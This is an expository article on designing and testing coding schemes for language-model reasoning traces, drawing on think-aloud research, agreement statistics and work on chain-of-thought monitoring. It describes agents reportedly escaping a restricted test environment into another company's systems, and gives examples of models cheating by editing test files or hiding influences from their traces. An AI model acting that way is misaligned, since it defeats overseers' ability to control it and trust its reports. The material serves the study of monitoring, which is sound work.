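# Designing reliable coding schemes for the steps in model reasoning traces

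## Think-aloud protocols, reasoning traces and the measurement of agreement

In the social sciences, coding means sorting recorded speech or text into categories so that researchers can count and compare what people said. Psychologists have long coded think-aloud protocols, the transcripts of people saying their thoughts aloud while they do a task. AI researchers now code reasoning traces, also called chains of thought, which are the text a language model writes while working towards an answer. A person talking is very different from a model generating text, but coders of either must decide where one step ends, which categories to use, and how to tell whether a second reader would have sorted the steps the same way.

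*What Is Going Through Your Mind?* (Güss, 2018) traces the think-aloud method to Wilhelm Wundt, a founder of experimental psychology, who asked people to attend to their own thinking and describe it. Behaviourists rejected such data because they wanted psychology to study only observable behaviour, but cognitive psychologists began using it again. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon recorded people thinking aloud while working on problems and derived the General Problem Solver, a computer model of human reasoning, from the transcripts.

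Transcripts are useful because we can learn little from an answer alone about how someone reached it. Güss describes an interview by the psychologist Alexander Luria with an illiterate villager in Central Asia. Luria explained that cotton grows only where it is hot and dry and that England is cold and damp, then asked whether cotton could grow there. The villager replied, "I've only been in the Kashgar country." A test would count this as a failed item, but the transcript shows that he was reasoning from places he knew at first hand and not from the premises. Güss also describes a student who practised memorising digits for 20 months and went from 7 digits to 80. His score could not have shown how he did it, but his reports after the trials did. He was a runner and grouped the digits into race times. For example, 3-5-1 became 3 minutes 51 seconds, close to the world record for the mile.

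Researchers code model traces partly for the same reason, to learn how models reach their answers, and partly to catch models misbehaving. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) sets out the idea that if a model reasons in ordinary language before it acts, an overseer can read the reasoning and look for an intent to do harm.

### Two excerpts and four categories

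The table shows a person and a model working out the side lengths of a rectangle with a perimeter of 26 and an area of 40. Both excerpts are invented for illustration.

| Source | Segment | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Person | "Okay, so it's 26 all the way round" | Given |
| Person | "so the two sides make 13" | Work |
| Person | "I'll just try some numbers" | Plan |
| Person | "six sevens, 42" | Work |
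| Person | "no, that's over" | Check |
| Person | "five eights, 40" | Work |
| Person | "and five and eight is 13, yeah" | Check |
| Model | "The perimeter is 26 and the area is 40." | Given |
| Model | "So l + w = 13 and lw = 40." | Work |
| Model | "The sides are the roots of x² − 13x + 40 = 0, so I can use the quadratic formula." | Plan |
| Model | "The discriminant is 169 − 160 = 9, so x = (13 ± 3)/2, which gives 8 and 5." | Work |
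| Model | "Wait, let me verify: 8 × 5 = 40 and 2(8 + 5) = 26." | Check |

Each row holds one segment, a stretch of text that receives one category label. A segment is "Given" if it repeats information from the problem, "Plan" if it announces a method, "Work" if it derives something new, and "Check" if it tests a result against the problem's conditions.

The choice of where each row begins and ends affects how many steps are counted. In the study that Güss uses as his main example, more than 500 people in five countries thought aloud while playing a fire-fighting commander in a computer simulation, and the researchers gave every idea its own spreadsheet cell. "I send truck 5 to city 1 // and then I will clear the forest" therefore filled two cells. The table above divides the person's speech into clauses but the model's text into sentences. The model's last sentence contains two tests and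 gets one label. If it were divided into clauses, it would count as two checks, and the model would look twice as careful for the same text.

The model's third segment is hard to code for another reason. It announces a method, which suggests Plan, but it also contains a new equation, which suggests Work. Coders settle such cases with a codebook, a written document that defines each category, lists what to include and exclude, and gives examples. Here the rule might be to choose Plan whenever a segment names a method that the writer has yet to carry out, even if the segment contains an equation. The opposite rule would work just as well, but the scheme is unreliable if coders follow different rules.

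*Achieving Reliability*, a textbook chapter on coding verbal data, describes how researchers test a codebook. A second person codes a sample without seeing the first person's labels, the two compare their labels, and the researcher revises the codebook's wording where they disagreed. Two to four rounds are normal. Each needs fresh material, because coders who see the same segments again start to remember the "correct" labels and stop applying the rules. During training, the researcher should not give spoken guidance that is missing from the codebook, since the aim is to test whether the written scheme works on its own. For the final check, a coder who had no part in developing the scheme labels at least a tenth of the data. Güss adds that coders should ideally not know the hypothesis.

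A coder assigns the labels. For reasoning traces, the coder is now often another language model, because people cannot read millions of traces. Researchers test an automatic coder by comparing its output with gold labels, which are human labels that the test treats as correct. But if two careful people would have disagreed about a segment, the gold label records only the judgment that prevailed, and an automatic coder that gives the other label is scored as wrong.

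Most schemes aim for categories that are exhaustive, so that every segment fits somewhere, and mutually exclusive, so that no segment fits in two places. This is mainly because, with exactly one label per segment, the counts add up to the number of segments and a statement such as "30% of the steps are checks" has a clear meaning. The usual agreement statistics also require each segment to fall in a single cell of a table. Researchers generally make a scheme exhaustive by adding a leftover category such as Other, but an unsure coder may use it far more readily than a colleague does. Mutually exclusive categories can fit the material badly when a segment has two functions, as the third segment does. A researcher who wants to record both can ask a series of yes-or-no questions about each segment (does it plan? does it calculate?), which amounts to running several two-category schemes side by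 side.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of intercoder agreement is the share of segments to which both coders gave the same label. Chance agreement inflates this share more when a scheme has few categories. Two people choosing labels at random will match half the time with two categories and a tenth of the time with ten, so 90% agreement is a much smaller achievement with two categories.

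Jacob Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The numerator is how far the coders' agreement exceeded chance, and the denominator is how far it could have exceeded chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. Suppose two coders decide whether each of 100 segments of a trace is a Check.

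| | Coder B: Check | Coder B: not Check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: Check | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| Coder A: not Check | 15 | 55 | 70 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The two coders agree on 25 + 55 = 80 of the 100 segments, so observed agreement is 0.80. Chance agreement is the agreement expected if each coder used each label as often as before but assigned the labels at random. Coder A uses Check 30% of the time and coder B 40%, so both would choose Check in 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12 of cases, and neither would in 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42 of cases. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.54, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.57. More than half of the observed agreement would therefore be expected by chance, and that share is larger when one category is rare.

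Krippendorff's alpha, developed by the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It differs from kappa mainly in how it estimates chance. Kappa uses how often each coder applies each label, whereas alpha pools all the labels and uses the probability that two drawn at random would differ. In the example, the pool holds 200 labels, 70 of them Check, and a random pair would differ 45.7% of the time. The coders actually differed 20% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.20/0.457 = 0.56, almost the same as kappa. Pooling also lets alpha handle more than two coders and segments that some coders skipped.

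Kappa and alpha diverge when coders favour different categories. *Achieving Reliability* reproduces two tables that Krippendorff constructed to show this. Each covers 100 segments and three categories, A, B and C, and in each the coders agree on 46 segments. In the first table, the 54 disagreements are spread evenly in all directions. In the second, they all run the same way, with one coder leaning heavily towards A and the other towards C. Kappa is 0.19 for the first table and 0.26 for the second. It is higher for the second because coders with opposite leanings would agree by chance on only 27% of segments, against 34% for coders with matching leanings, so the same 46% agreement is further above chance. Alpha is 0.19 for both tables. On this point alpha is the better statistic, because a scheme is not more reliable when two coders misread it in opposite directions. *Achieving Reliability*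 recommends comparing how often each coder used each category, and reporting alpha where the two measures diverge.

The most cited thresholds for agreement come from Krippendorff's textbook, *Content Analysis*, which advises researchers to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and to draw only tentative conclusions from data between 0.667 and 0.80. For kappa, *Achieving Reliability* lists rules of thumb for good agreement at 0.75, 0.80 and 0.81, from three different sets of authors. Güss cites a more lenient scale, on which anything above 0.75 is excellent, 0.60 to 0.75 is good and 0.40 to 0.60 is fair. The kappa of 0.57 from the worked example is thus "fair" on the scale Güss cites, while the matching alpha of 0.56 is too low even for tentative conclusions by Krippendorff's standard. *Achieving Reliability* acknowledges, following the methodologist Kimberly Neuendorf, that no uniform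 standard exists.

There are better reasons for distrust than the lack of consensus. A single coefficient averages over categories, and the average can hide the one category that a study is about. The chapter's own worked example has 16 segments and four categories (Business, User, System and Team). The coders agree on 14 segments, and both kappa and alpha come to 0.83, which clears every threshold above. But both disagreements concern Team. One coder used that label three times and the other only once. Collapse the data to the question "Team or not?" and kappa drops to 0.45. Anyone who had built the scheme in order to find Team segments would have a poor instrument with an excellent score. (Sixteen segments are also very few: one more disagreement would move any of these figures a good deal.)

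A fixed threshold also doesn't account for how the labels will be used. Korbak and colleagues point out that a monitor with many false alarms can still be useful if responding to an alarm takes little effort, such as having the model try again. A monitor whose alarms shut down a week-long job needs to be much more discriminating. A kappa that is ample for the first use could therefore be far too low for the second.

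### Reliability and validity

Agreement is evidence that a coding scheme is reliable, meaning that it gives the same results whoever applies it. Reliability is separate from validity, which is whether a label captures what it is supposed to capture, and a scheme can have either one without the other.

A coding scheme can be reliable without being valid. Suppose coders must label every segment that contains the word "wait" as Check. Two people will agree perfectly, as would a one-line script, and kappa will be 1. But if the model writes "wait" as filler and then repeats the same calculation, the segment will be labeled Check even though no check took place.

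Agreement can also be low when one coder's labels are all correct. *Achieving Reliability* prints a transcript of someone talking while scrolling through a file on a computer: "Oh, I'm here. I just went off the screen." A colleague who sat beside the speaker could correctly label what each "here" and "this" refers to, but a second coder with only the transcript would have to guess, so the two would often disagree. The chapter calls such phenomena opaque, and contrasts them with transparent ones, such as whether a speaker mentions an author by name, which almost any reader can judge. Its most opaque example is whether a speaker is deliberately lying, which perhaps only the speaker can answer. This is a problem for anyone who wants to monitor models, since deception is one of the main things to look for.

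Poor agreement between coders limits how accurate their labels can be overall, because when two coders put a segment into different, mutually exclusive categories, at least one of them is wrong. High agreement does not guarantee accuracy, since an automatic coder that reproduces the gold labels perfectly also reproduces every mistake in them.

A label may describe the text of a trace correctly while the text misdescribes the computation behind it. The model in the table wrote that it would use the quadratic formula, but reading the trace cannot establish whether the numbers 8 and 5 came from that formula or were available to the model before it wrote anything. Psychologists have argued over the human version of this problem for as long as they have collected verbal reports.

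### Monitoring, faithfulness and monitorability

Korbak and colleagues describe a chain-of-thought monitor as an automated system that reads a model's trace, along with other relevant information, and flags suspicious or potentially harmful interactions. The developer can then block the response, substitute a safer action or investigate. In coding-scheme terms, the monitor is a coder with two categories, and the segment it codes may be as long as an entire session.

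Korbak and colleagues give two reasons, necessity and propensity, to expect incriminating content in a trace. The necessity argument rests on the design of the transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all leading models. A transformer produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token information passes upwards through a fixed stack of layers. A result from a late layer can reach an early one only through the text the model has already written. A long enough chain of dependent steps therefore has to run through the trace, which serves as the model's working memory. The propensity argument is that models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. Models that cheated or sabotaged a task have often written things like "Let's hack" beforehand.

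Propensity is weaker support than necessity, because a habit can disappear when training changes. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that necessity has limits too. It implies only that some of the reasoning behind a hard task appears in the trace, so the visible part could be innocuous while the rest is not. Some harmful actions may also need little reasoning.

Developers monitor their models on a large scale. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports that in March 2026 OpenAI had a model review its internal coding agents' tool use and reasoning after their sessions ended and pass suspicious cases to people. The company described a more elaborate successor that October. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers (activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation),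 backed by human responders. According to webindia123's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* (2026), the probes look at patterns in a model's internal activity, and the reviewers assess conversations and tool use. The system covers every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, along with all internal traffic of Codex, the company's coding agent.

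The expansion was a response to an internal cybersecurity test in which OpenAI's agents broke out of their restricted environment and eventually into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In a simulation of those events, the upgraded monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the point when the real agents reached Hugging Face. This kind of monitoring uses reasoning traces as one source of evidence, alongside actions and internal activity.

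Two terms describe how useful a trace is to such a system. Faithfulness is whether the trace reflects what produced the model's answer. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably a monitor can infer the property of interest, such as a particular behaviour, from the available trace. Monitorability therefore depends on the monitor as well as the model, so a better monitor can raise it without any change to the model.

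Faithfulness and monitorability often go together, but a trace can have one without the other. Suppose a model adds two numbers by some internal shortcut but writes out the carrying method taught in school, then writes that it will edit the test file so that its broken program passes, and does so. Its account of the addition is unfaithful, but the trace still contains everything a monitor needs to detect the cheating. If a model instead reasons in a private shorthand and uses every symbol of it, the trace could be entirely faithful, yet a monitor could not understand it. Faithfulness is also very hard to establish, since it requires knowing what really produced the answer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) therefore treats monitorability as the more concrete goal and measures two parts of it, legibility (whether a reader can follow the trace) and coverage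 (whether the trace contains the reasoning that the answer required).

Even monitorability takes care to test. A common method is to change the model's input, for instance by adding a hint at the answer, and check whether a monitor can tell from the trace that the hint had an influence. *Learning to Be Monitored* points out that a model that gives the hinted answer might have given it without the hint. In that case, a trace that never mentions the hint conceals nothing, and a monitor that detects no influence is correct.

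When monitoring fails, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes three causes: the trace lacks the relevant information, the trace contains it in a form that readers cannot understand, or the trace is clear and the monitor misjudges it. Better categories and a better codebook address the third cause and may help a little with the second. They cannot fix the first, and the trend there is unfavourable. In September 2026, safety researchers observed that Astra seemed to do less of its reasoning in visible text (Constantin, 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*). Two months later, Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, examined how well OpenAI's models reason without a trace and how far they can control what they write in one. Both are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but the researchers expect,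 based on the two together, that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent.

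## When a verbal report counts as evidence of a thought process

A transcript is worth coding as a record of thinking only if it is reliably related to that thinking. Psychologists call a report veridical if it matches the process it describes, without omitting or inventing steps. The best-known dispute about when reports are veridical is between two articles in *Psychological Review*. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) concluded that people may have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments and choices. Ericsson and Simon (1980) replied in *Verbal Reports as Data* that verbal reports are sound evidence if researchers collect them properly.

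### Stockings, cords and plausible reasons

In one experiment, Nisbett and Wilson posed as consumer researchers and asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, perhaps because shoppers habitually hold off on choosing the first things they see. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the interviewer asked whether it could have had an effect, virtually everyone denied it.

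In a 1931 experiment on problem solving, the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from the ceiling of a cluttered laboratory, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked subjects to tie the ends together. Subjects easily found some solutions, such as lengthening one cord with an extension lead, but Maier kept asking for another. After they had been stuck for several minutes, he walked across the room and casually set one cord swinging. They typically made a pendulum within 45 seconds by tying a weight to a cord.

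Maier immediately asked where the idea had come from. "It just dawned on me" was a typical answer. One subject, a psychology professor, described an image of monkeys swinging from trees. Even after persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the swinging cord. Some subjects had also seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had already found did not help. All of them credited the twirled weight and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

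Nisbett and Wilson propose that when people are asked what caused their behaviour, they judge which of the available causes would plausibly produce it, rather than recalling the cause from memory. They base this judgement on theories they share with the people around them. A weight on a string looks like a good source for the idea of a pendulum, and the quality of a stocking looks like a good reason to choose it. On this account, people are often right, but only because the real cause is often plausible.

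If so, an outsider should do as well as the person concerned. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by asking women to read an application for a job at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied five details: the applicant's looks, her academic record, whether she had spilled coffee at the interview, whether she had been in a car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Readers rated her on four qualities and then estimated how each detail had affected each rating. Observers who never saw the application made the same estimates from short descriptions of the details.

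For ratings of intelligence, the readers' estimates correlated 0.94 with the actual effects, and the observers' correlated 0.98. For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the readers' correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the observers did about equally badly. The two groups' estimates correlated with each other at 0.77 to 0.99. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed a stricter test of awareness, which counts an accurate report only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

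The observer comparison is the best idea in the article, but the data behind it are thin. Each correlation compares group averages across only five details, and an average cannot show whether a particular reader was right about herself. Critics who reanalysed the experiment argued that the statistical tests were inappropriate and that the readers had some access to their own processes. Nisbett and Wilson also acknowledged weaknesses in their other studies. The shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and the factor the experimenters manipulated might have been one of several causes, and not the most important. The studies also did not show that people could *never* report accurately. To show that, they wrote, researchers would have to take steps such as interrupting a process as it happened and telling people to attend to it closely. Thinking aloud is much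 closer to those conditions than answering questions afterwards.

### Ericsson and Simon's model

Ericsson and Simon compared verbal reports to measurements in physics. Anyone who weighs an object relies on at least a rudimentary theory of the balance, and anyone who records a verbal report needs a theory of how people produce one. Theirs is deliberately simple, so that psychologists with different views of memory could accept it:

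1. The senses take in far more than a person can attend to. Recognition, which may take only a tenth of a second, matches some of it to patterns in long-term memory.
2. Whatever the person attends to enters short-term memory, which holds perhaps four familiar patterns at a time. New information displaces old.
3. Some of this information also reaches long-term memory, but storing a new pattern takes around eight to ten seconds, and retrieving it later can fail or bring back something similar but wrong.
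4. A report of thinking can draw only on what is in short-term memory at that moment or on what the person manages to retrieve.

Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in their head might at various points hold 45, 7, the carried 3, the intermediate product 315 and finally 765 in short-term memory, and could say any of these aloud. Someone adding 3 and 4 has no intermediate step to report, because 7 comes directly from long-term memory. The same is true of recognising a face. With practice, steps that once passed through short-term memory can become automatic, so an expert may be unable to report steps that a beginner can.

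The model then separates reports by how much extra work the speaker has to do.

| Level | What the speaker does | Example | Predicted effect on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Says information that is already in verbal form | Speaking the intermediate results of a multiplication | None |
| 2 | Puts attended, non-verbal information into words | Naming the shape and colour of figures while sorting them | Possibly slower, but the same course of thought |
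| 3 | Selects, infers or explains | Giving a reason for every move in a puzzle | May change the course of thought |

The last column covers reactivity, which occurs when reporting changes the thinking. The level of a report also affects its veridicality, or how accurately it reflects the thinking. At the first two levels, the speaker reports something already in mind, but at the third, the speaker may have to produce information that played no part in the task.

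The value of a verbal report as evidence depends partly on when it is given. A concurrent report, given during the task, draws on short-term memory. A retrospective report given immediately afterwards can still use some of the same contents, but a later one depends on retrieval. The wording of the question also matters, particularly after a long series of trials, when asking "How did you do these tasks?" can lead people to theorise. Ericsson and Simon compare three ways of learning that someone pursued a subgoal X. The best evidence is an unprompted remark such as "I was first trying to get X". An answer to "Which subgoals did you use?" is weaker, because the person can tell from the question what the experimenter wants to hear. A "yes" to "Did you use X?" is weaker still, because the person could say it without remembering anything.

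Information may be missing from even a good protocol because the person never attended to it, attended to it without saying it, or forgot it before they could say it. People also tend to fall silent under heavy load, which is often when a researcher would most like to hear from them. Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker's view that a protocol is relatively reliable for what it contains but not for what it omits. A count of Check segments therefore measures how often someone voiced a check, and the person may have made other checks silently.

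### What the reply settles

Ericsson and Simon use this model to explain inaccurate reports as the result of asking people for information they never attended to. Many of the experiments Nisbett and Wilson review compared groups in different conditions. Participants could not remember why they had behaved differently from someone in another group, because they had never made that comparison. Researchers also asked people how they would have reacted to a situation they had not been in. In both cases, people had no memory to consult, so they had to infer an answer.

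The stockings fit this explanation well. The effect of position showed up across the choices of 52 people, and no single shopper could observe it. Maier's experiment needs a different explanation, since his subjects presumably saw the cord move. Ericsson and Simon point out, as other writers often had not, that the subjects who described the solution as arriving in one step did not report the hint, while everyone who described more than one step did. Perhaps the hint led so directly to the idea that it was gone from short-term memory before anyone asked. Forgetting alone cannot explain why people credited the useless hint, which Ericsson and Simon do not discuss, but Nisbett and Wilson's theory of plausible causes can.

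Reports given *during* a task did better. Ericsson and Simon found only one study that claimed to show a conflict between concurrent reports and behaviour. In it, people sorted cards into two piles while stating the rule they were following. When the experimenters rewarded correct sorting, people put 71.8% of cards in the right pile but stated a suitable rule on only 48.4% of trials, which suggested they knew more than they could say. But guesses between two piles are right half the time. If people knew the answer on 43.6% of trials and guessed on the rest, they would sort 43.6 + 28.2 = 71.8% of cards correctly, so there was no hidden knowledge to explain. (Kappa likewise corrects agreement between coders for chance.) When Don Dulany and Daniel O'Connell repeated the experiment, people put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

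The two sides agree on a good deal. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to, what they plan and what intermediate results they have reached, all of which Ericsson and Simon place in short-term memory. Ericsson and Simon accept that people questioned later about causes often infer them. So an intermediate result that someone speaks during a task is good evidence, but a later explanation of why they acted is poor evidence unless something else supports it.

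Nisbett and Wilson still disagree with Ericsson and Simon about what it means to report a *process*. Nisbett and Wilson describe an acquaintance who claimed to know how he had remembered his mother's maiden name. He said he had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same. In their view, this only raises the same question again, because he could not say how he had remembered his uncle's name. Ericsson and Simon accept this limit. They treat a protocol as a series of states, and the researcher must find a process that would produce those states.

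Nobody had measured what the people in Nisbett and Wilson's studies attended to, and Ericsson and Simon admit in their reply that they "can only speculate" until someone does. Without that measurement, researchers could explain away any wrong report by saying that the person never attended to what they were asked about. This explanation is of little use unless researchers decide in advance what people should be able to report.

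In 1998 the education researcher Peter Smagorinsky argued that putting thoughts into speech is a process "through which thinking reaches a new level of articulation", and so changes them. Ericsson and Simon (1998), in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, agreed that this happens when people describe or explain their thinking to someone else, but denied that it happens when they merely think aloud. Their procedure starts with warm-up problems because people, especially students, are so used to explaining themselves. Someone multiplying 24 by 36 while thinking aloud might say "carry the 2", "fourteen", "one forty four", "let's see" and "seven twenty", which would explain little to a listener.

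The distinction between thinking aloud and explaining to others settles part of the argument, since the two sides were largely talking about different kinds of speech. Ericsson and Simon dismissed Smagorinsky's examples because the examples contained descriptions and explanations addressed to others, and so did not count as thinking aloud. That is fair if the instructions or the form of the speech identify such passages. But if a passage is classed as explanation because it changed the thinking, the claim that thinking aloud changes nothing becomes true by definition. A researcher who wants to use the distinction therefore needs a small coding scheme for telling the two kinds of speech apart.

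### Whether the conditions hold for a model

A reasoning trace appears to meet Ericsson and Simon's conditions fairly well, because it comes before the answer, is specific to one problem, and doesn't require asking the model afterwards what it did. But it resembles a human verbal report less when we consider why those conditions matter for people.

The first difference between people and language models is memory. People hold the material they are working on in a small short-term store and draw their reports from that same store, so a spoken intermediate result is evidence that the person was using it. A language model has no such store. It has the internal activity it computes for each token, and as much of the text so far as fits in its input. No equivalent limit forces it to put into words whatever matters most to its answer. The nearest substitute is the necessity argument from Korbak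 and colleagues, which covers only long chains of dependent steps.

Timing is also less informative for a model's trace than for a person's report. When people report their thoughts during a task, the relevant thoughts are still in mind, which is an advantage over reporting them later. A trace always appears before the final answer, but that answer may be effectively determined before the model writes the first step. If so, the steps are closer to a justification after the fact.

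The third difference makes a trace better evidence than a verbal report when its later steps depend on the earlier ones. When someone thinks aloud at Level 1 or 2, their words are supposed to be a by-product, and their thinking should run the same course in silence. A model's words become input for everything it writes next, so they can do part of the computation. In this respect a trace is more like working on paper than thinking aloud. Ericsson and Simon note in their 1998 article that many scientists regard writing as the most effective way to develop their thinking, because they can criticise and refine an idea once it is in front of them. Later steps don't necessarily depend on every line, though, just as a person who has already seen the result can write out a proof for show.

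A fourth condition is that the speaker is not addressing an audience. Ericsson and Simon tell people to concentrate on the task and not to explain themselves to anyone. Models learn to write from text mostly addressed to readers, and further training shapes their style. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026) examined how far a model's think-aloud remarks differ from human ones. They used 630 remarks from ten students who had thought aloud while working through chemistry problems with tutoring software. They gave GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, the student's previous remark and asked it to produce the next one as a novice would. In a second setup, they also gave it the problem, the student's earlier inputs and the tutor's feedback.

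The model's remarks were much longer than the students' and followed much more smoothly from what came before. After one student said "Two atoms", the model began, "Alright, let me try to lay this out step by step", and reconstructed the whole problem. The researchers measured how similar in meaning each remark was to the text before it, on a scale where 1 is the most similar. The model's remarks scored 0.22 higher than the students' in the first condition and 0.44 higher in the second, so more information made the imitation smoother and in this respect less realistic. The model also overestimated the students. The students got about 36% of steps right, but the model put their chances at 69% on average in the first condition and 83% in the second. A smaller open model showed the same tendencies.

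Borchers and colleagues suggest two main reasons: models don't have the limits on working memory that make people hesitate and break off, and their training text contains many polished solutions by experts. The experiment doesn't test either explanation. It also asked a model to play a student rather than recording the trace a model writes while solving a problem for itself. Still, it is a good reason to check categories from human protocols before applying them to models. A person who pauses or says "let's see" may be searching their memory, but the same words from a model may only be a habit of style, and so may a smooth explanation.

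Ericsson and Simon found that protocols generally contain no motives or reasons unless the experimenter asks for them, and asking for them produces Level 3 reports. A monitor, however, often looks for motives. Coders can apply a content category such as "The model writes that it will edit the test file" directly to the text. But "The model edits the test file because it wants a higher score" is a causal claim of the kind that people get wrong about themselves, and a sentence in the trace that gives this reason does not establish it.

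### The case against reading traces as explanations

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a trace is neither necessary nor sufficient for an interpretation that people can trust. It estimates that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers involving chains of thought treated them as a way to interpret models. The paper calls a trace faithful only if its steps are sound, the conclusion causally depends on them, and the trace discloses all the relevant causes. One test of the second requirement is to replace a statement in the trace with its opposite. If the model still gives the same answer, the statement was not a reason for that answer.

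Their evidence comes from earlier experiments. In one, researchers rearranged multiple-choice questions so that the correct option was always in the same place. Models tended to choose the option in that position, and their traces justified the choice without mentioning the position, much as the shoppers had justified theirs. Experiments that plant a hint at the answer give similar results. In another kind of failure, a model miscalculates the hypotenuse of a triangle as 16 and then, a few lines later, uses the correct value of 13 without comment, so the 13 did not come from the written calculation.

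One possible reply, based on Duncker's rule, is that omitting the influence of position makes a trace incomplete but does not discredit everything in it. A monitor may need only one incriminating sentence. Barez and colleagues themselves accept that writing out steps often improves a model's performance and that an incomplete trace can still give enough insight for a particular purpose. They recommend against treating a trace as *sufficient* without further verification, which is compatible with using it as one source among several.

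In another of their examples, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, added 36 and 59 by combining something like a lookup table with a rough estimate of the sum. When asked how it had found the answer, it described the carrying method taught in school. The model was answering a general question after the fact, and Ericsson and Simon would not have trusted a person's answer under those conditions either. Its answer is little evidence of what it would have written while working on a harder sum.

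The reply is weaker for the triangle example, where the trace leaves something out and also includes a step, the hypotenuse of 16, that the rest of the solution did not use. Duncker's rule assumes that what people say while thinking was at least in their minds, and we can't safely assume the same of a model. The experiments tested models from 2023 to early 2025, so their failure rates may not apply to current models. Even so, a coder still needs evidence from outside the trace to treat a step as part of the computation.

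### Checking a trace against something else

For people, Ericsson and Simon get some of this evidence from task analysis, in which they work out beforehand what steps a problem could require and then compare the protocol with those steps. Zhang, Jin and Xue (2026) apply the same logic to models in *Reasoning-Trace Analysis Using Large Language Models for Interpretable Q-Matrix Construction*, treating a trace as a claim to test against external criteria. A Q-matrix is a table of the skills each test question requires. Theirs covered fraction subtraction and had four skills: basic subtraction, simplifying, separating whole numbers from fractions, and borrowing from a whole number. Four models solved the problems and labelled each step with the skill it used, and the researchers built a Q-matrix from the labels.

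The first ten problems each required all four skills. Three of the four models solved every problem and labelled every skill. GPT-4o mini solved only five but labelled all four skills on eight, so at least three of its traces had a full set of labels and a wrong answer. When it left out a label, it had usually performed the operation inside a step labelled as another skill. Without reading the trace, someone could mistake this segmentation problem for a reasoning problem. Six further problems tested whether the models were simply naming every skill each time. Doing so would have matched 15 of 24 entries, but all four models matched 23 or 24.

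The researchers then used 11 test questions for which experts had already written a Q-matrix. On average, the matrices built from traces matched 81% of the experts' entries. The researchers examined four sets of results most closely and found 32 disagreements. In 29 of them, the experts had listed a skill that the model had not. Half of the 32 concerned simplifying, on the same four questions for every model. The experts had assigned skills by type of question, but the particular numbers did not always require simplifying, and the prompt ruled out that label when a result was already in its simplest form. Removing the labelling rules reversed most of the affected labels for one model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The experts may also have been wrong, because two statistical methods applied to the answers of 536 test-takers flagged three of the experts' entries for removal, including simplifying on two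 of the four questions.

An external criterion can therefore reveal faults in the labels, the prompt or the criterion itself. It can show that a trace describes what the problem needs, but not that the model computed its answer as the trace describes. Another weakness is that the models supplied the labels and nobody coded the steps independently. In Ericsson and Simon's terms, asking for a skill label at each step is a Level 3 instruction, because the model has to classify its work as well as do it.

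Zhang and colleagues also asked the models to fill in the Q-matrix directly, without solving any problems. These matrices matched 88% of the experts' entries, more than the matrices built from traces did. The models were in effect playing the part of Nisbett and Wilson's observers, guessing from a description of the problem what a solution would involve. Agreement with the experts is therefore poor evidence that a trace records anything about how a particular model solved a problem.

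Traces are more informative where an observer would guess wrong. On all ten problems in the first set, GPT-4o mini tried to subtract before borrowing, and borrowed only once it had reached a negative number. The other three models borrowed first. A list of the required skills could not have revealed this difference. To test a monitor the same way, one coder sees the task, the model's actions and the trace, while another sees only the task and the actions. If both detect misbehaviour equally well, the trace has added nothing, however convincing it is. Some cases should have an obvious but false explanation, as Maier's did when he twirled the weight. Otherwise, a coder who relies on plausible theories will look as good as one who has learned something from the trace.

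## Whether reporting or being graded changes the reasoning

Asking people to report their reasoning may change it, even when the report is accurate. Psychologists test for this by having some people think aloud while solving problems and a control group solve the same problems silently, then comparing the two groups' accuracy and speed. Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, ran such a test on four very different tasks because they doubted that researchers could tell from theory alone when thinking aloud was harmless.

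Russo and colleagues distinguish two ways a protocol can be invalid. It can be reactive, meaning that reporting changes the thinking, even if only by slowing it down, or it can lack veridicality, meaning that the report doesn't match the thinking. Speakers may leave out thoughts they had (errors of omission) or report thoughts that never occurred (errors of commission). Russo and colleagues consider errors of commission usually more serious, since a coder will count an invented step as real. They tested mainly for reactivity because they saw little point in asking whether a report matches a process that the reporting has already altered.

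### Four tasks, silent and aloud

Twenty-four students attended five two-hour sessions, the first for practice. In each of the other four, they did a different task with 45 test problems. They gave no reports in one session, reported while solving each problem in another, and reported immediately after each problem in the remaining two, using a different method each time. They earned five cents for each correct answer.

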